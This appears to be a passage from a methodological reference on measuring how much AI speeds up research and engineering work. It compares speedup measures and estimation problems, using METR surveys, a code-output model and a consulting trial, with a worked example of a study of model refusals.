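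Value falls between the other two measures in both rows, and the first row shows why. With AI, four documents and four pull requests take six hours, so the engineer could have kept the old mix and produced a third more of each in an eight-hour day, worth 1.33 times as much as before. The engineer chose a different mix, which must be worth at least that much. Before AI, the new mix would have taken 12 hours, so the engineer could have produced two-thirds of it in a day. The engineer chose four of each instead, so the old output was worth at least two-thirds of the new, and value can't have risen by more than a factor of 1.5.

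*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the general proof, which economists have long used to put bounds on changes in the cost of living. The proof assumes that people divide their time in the way that produces the most value, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

Both assumptions can fail. If the engineer's employer had little use for extra output, so that value was the fourth root of documents × pull requests, the value ratio in the first row would be 1.19, below the uplift on old tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill also define value by how much longer equally valuable work would take without AI, and that ratio would still be 1.41.

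People also divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong about that. Someone who moves work towards tasks that AI slows down without their noticing could have a lower uplift on new tasks than on old ones. METR says that people may also choose tasks to learn the tools, and that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticized METR's assumptions about value, and its economists replied that the ordering holds under broader assumptions.

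### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks differs most from the gain in value for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, which METR calls Cadillac tasks. One of the two economists began building personal apps when Claude Code could produce a working one in a single attempt. An app that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that he never thought they were worth much. Cunningham and Whitfill show that for tasks like this, the uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

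A small amount of this work has a large effect on the total. In the report on its survey of technical workers, METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the week's uplift on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9.

Cadillac tasks are probably common. When METR examined its own staff's Claude Code sessions, one person said that 3.5 of the eight pull requests in a sample wouldn't have existed without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. In an Anthropic survey that METR cites, 27% of Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done without AI. METR staff have used AI to build a web interface for monitoring long agent runs, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. A researcher could easily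 add either to the refusal study.

### The same calculation for one study

METR defines its measures for a person's whole mix of work. Applying them to one task that grew is this reference's own extension.

Suppose a small version of the refusal study has a core scope of one model, which takes 10 hours without AI and 6 hours with it. The researchers with AI then analyze two more models and submit all three analyses at hour 9. Without AI, the three-model study would take 24 hours.

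| Speedup | Calculation | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10 / 9 = 1.11 | A small study without AI and a larger one with it |
| Core scope | 10 / 6 = 1.67 | The same small study in both arms |
| Grown scope | 24 / 9 = 2.67 | The same larger study, with and without AI |

The core scope corresponds to METR's old tasks and the grown scope to its new ones. The raw ratio has no equivalent in METR's framework because it divides the time for one piece of work by the time for a different one, but it is still the answer to the treatment-policy question.

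A trial measures three of the four times: the 10 hours in the arm without AI, the 6 hours at the core-scope checkpoint, and the 9 hours at the final submission. Nobody does the three-model study without AI, so an expert has to estimate the 24 hours.

The core-scope speedup should therefore be the main result. The grown-scope speedup is a useful rough indication of how much more the AI might have done, if researchers label it as an estimate.

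### Estimating the hours that nobody worked

Estimates of time without AI are often off by a large factor. In METR's transcript analysis, a language model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of human estimates. If the 24 hours in the example could be anywhere from 12 to 48, the speedup for the grown task could range from 1.3 to 5.3.

Epoch AI had three language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each of 7,524 pull requests merged into the code for OpenAI's Codex. The estimates nearly agreed on which pull requests were bigger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

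A trial can correct for this because it has measured how long the core scope takes. Suppose the expert guesses 15 hours for one model and 36 hours for three, and the arm without AI averages 10 hours for one. Scaling both guesses by 10/15 makes the first match the measured time and reduces the second to 24 hours. This assumes that the expert overestimates both studies by the same proportion, which is plausible when the larger study is more of the same work, but much less so if the researcher moved on to a different question.

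The expert should estimate the time before learning how long the researcher took. The expert's instructions can follow METR's, which told the judge to leave out work that exists only because of AI, such as setting up agents, fixing trivial bugs that an agent introduced, and writing long plans that a person would have skipped. METR also found that its judge tended to estimate more time than people did, partly because it based its estimates on a generic experienced engineer, while the staff specialized in the tasks they were doing. For the refusal study, the expert should picture the same researcher at the end of the core scope, with code that already works for one model.

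Alternatively, the designer could pay some participants without AI to continue past their checkpoint to three models. In the example, this would take 14 extra hours per person and would replace most of the guesswork with a measurement. It works only if studies tend to grow in the same direction, because the designer has to choose the extra work in advance.

Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose ten studies each take 10 hours without AI and 6 with it, but one grows into a larger project that takes 12 hours in total with AI and that an expert estimates would take 200 without it. The core-scope speedup is still 1.67, but the grown-scope speedup is (90 + 200) / (54 + 12), or 4.4. Most of the difference comes from the expert's estimate for that one project.

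### When value falls outside the range

By analogy with METR's ordering, the gain in value should lie between the core-scope speedup of 1.67 and the grown-scope speedup of 2.67, but this depends on how much the extra work is worth. If the three-model study is worth k times as much as the one-model study, the AI arm produces k units of value in 9 hours and the other arm produces one unit in 10, so the ratio of value per hour is 10k/9.

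| Worth of three models compared with one (k) | Gain in value per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.22 |
| 2.4 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 3.33 |

The gain lies between the two speedups only if k is between 1.5 and 2.4. If k is below 1.5, the researchers would have done better to stop at hour 6 and spend the next three hours on another study like the first. If k is above 2.4, the larger study would have been the better use of time even without AI, so the unassisted researchers should have done it too.

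If researchers always chose well, k would stay within these limits. But they may choose badly, for example because an assistant suggests a second model and makes the work pleasant. If the extra models only confirm the first result and nobody needed the confirmation, k is close to 1, and the gain in value falls to the raw ratio of 1.11.

Research can also be worth more than anyone expected. If the second model refuses for an entirely different reason, that finding may be worth more than the original study. The researchers without AI didn't choose to forgo it, because they couldn't have known about it. Twice as much research also doesn't generally have twice the value, so the ordering is a weaker guide for one study than for an engineer's week.

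METR says the developers in its trials probably chose tasks that were neither quite what they would have done before AI nor quite what they would do with AI always available. Their speedups may therefore fall between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new ones, even when no task grows after assignment.

### Self-reported speed and value

People's answers to a questionnaire about whether extra work was worthwhile depend heavily on the question. In METR's survey, which ran from February to April 2026, the median respondent said that AI made their work 3 times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work was, the median respondent said 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

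One value question asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, also without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. METR expected the number of copies to be higher, because people lose time coordinating, but the answers didn't clearly show this. Another version asked what fraction of the value would remain, and the answers were not roughly the reciprocal of the answers in months, as they should have been.

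A question about speed also has a more basic ambiguity, because respondents can think of the tasks they would have done anyway or the tasks they do now. METR guesses that people who answer such surveys often think of the tasks they do now. A participant in the example could honestly report a speedup of either 1.67 or 2.67. Researchers who ask participants to estimate their speedup should ask separately about the one-model study and about everything the participants handed in.

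METR also has doubts about the size of the value estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest figures of any subgroup, possibly because they knew that people had overestimated AI's benefit in the past. METR looked closely at seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. It could see public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and most participants were paid, so the medians may not represent technical workers in general. METR suggests asking managers how much more value their staff produce, since managers may be less biased.

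The answers can vary just as much when everyone has worked on the same task. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists used a Gemini-based assistant to write an 8,000-word report on the stability of an Atlantic ocean current. The software logged 46.5 hours of work over 104 versions. Afterwards, the scientists estimated that a comparable report would take 100 to 200 hours without AI, which implies a speedup of 2.2 to 4.3. But on a separate question, 31% chose "more than 10 times", which would mean more than 465 hours.

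Both figures are weakly supported. The log may have missed offline reading and included some idle time. No group wrote the report without AI, as Buck and colleagues acknowledge, and the scientists who gave the estimates were among the paper's authors. The 46.5 hours were at least measured, and in a research trial they would correspond to the 9 hours in the example. The study has no equivalent of the 10 or the 6.

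### Inferring uplift from code output

Companies can also try to estimate speedup from their staff's output, as METR's model of the eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic does. Thomas Kwa, who published the model in July 2026, stressed that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

Kwa supposes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If the code is as useful as it used to be, and if a researcher's total output depends on code and other work in the same way as it does for METR's engineer, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. The uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over the range Kwa considers most relevant for how well code substitutes for other work.

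If coding takes up half of an eight-hour day and becomes eight times faster, the uplift on old tasks is 8 / 4.5 = 1.8 and the uplift on new tasks is 36 / 8 = 4.5. A company could choose 8, 1.8 or 4.5 for its headline.

Kwa's best guess is lower, at about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long for the same job, a central estimate that he calls sketchy, the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. His colleague Nate Rush thinks that, after allowing for both longer code and low-value code, the real increase in code could be only about 2.5 times. By Kwa's simplest formula, that would give an uplift of √2.5, or about 1.6.

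The disagreement is about how much of the new code is worth having, which is the same question as the one about k in the refusal study. Counting lines can't settle it. Anthropic could make progress by checking a sample of its own code, and Kwa suggests that Anthropic's internal data would resolve some of these doubts. In a trial, blinded judges can examine the extra work directly.

### Measures that combine quality and time

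Some experiments pay for both speed and value instead of choosing between them. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 if an expert graded it at least 5 out of 7. Merali then compared participants' earnings per minute.

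| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade out of 7 | 3.32 | 3.91 | +0.60 |
| Base pay per minute | $0.69 | $1.24 | +81% |
| Pay per minute, including bonuses | $0.73 | $1.79 | +146% |

Merali attributes about 53% of the rise in total pay per minute to speed and 47% to quality. This split probably overstates quality's share, because someone who finishes sooner also earns the bonus in fewer minutes.

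The 146% gain depends on the size of the bonus. If people had worked in the same way for a bonus of $7.50, the gain would have been about 113%, and for $30 about 204%. Any measure that combines quality and time requires someone to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure AI agents, makes the same point about scores that subtract the cost of the work from its value.

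The method would handle a study that has grown quite well. Before randomization, the designer could assign 100 points to the core scope and 25 to each extra model that the judges accept as useful. In the example, the arm without AI earns 100 points in 10 hours. The AI arm takes 9 hours and earns 150 points if the judges accept both extra models, which is 1.67 times as many points per hour, or 100 points if they accept neither, which is 1.11 times as many. A researcher who reaches the time cap with nothing to show earns no points, but the hours still count, so unfinished tasks need no special treatment. The designer should divide total points by total hours in each arm, because averaging each task's rate would give too much weight to short tasks.

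Setting the prices is hard. A client can say what a better slide deck is worth, but nobody can say with much confidence how much more an explanation of refusals is worth if it covers a second model. The prices should come from people who would use the research, and the trial should show how the result changes if the prices are halved or doubled.

The grades would also have to be more reliable than one expert's opinion. Merali's tasks took about 26 minutes on average, so individual graders' mistakes could average out over hundreds of submissions. A research trial might have only 24 tasks, and whether one judge's grade fell just above or just below 5, and so earned a bonus, would then depend largely on luck. With several judges, paying in proportion to their average grade would be safer than paying a bonus at a threshold.

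Merali's results may not carry over to research. The gain in total pay was $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing tasks, but only $0.34, not statistically distinguishable from zero, on tasks that involved several steps with outside tools. Participants could use only a text chatbot with limited access to tools, so current agents would probably do better on the second type.

METR's review describes a simpler measure that needs no prices. Its "cost of pass" is the cost of one attempt, here in hours, divided by the probability that the attempt succeeds. Suppose an attempt at the core scope takes 10 hours without AI and judges accept 80% of submissions, while with AI it takes 6 hours and they accept 60%. Each accepted study then takes 12.5 hours without AI and 10 hours with it, so the speedup is 1.25, compared with 1.67 if acceptance rates are ignored. The calculation assumes that researchers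 start over after a failed attempt. They usually build on it instead, so timing the work until acceptance suits research better.
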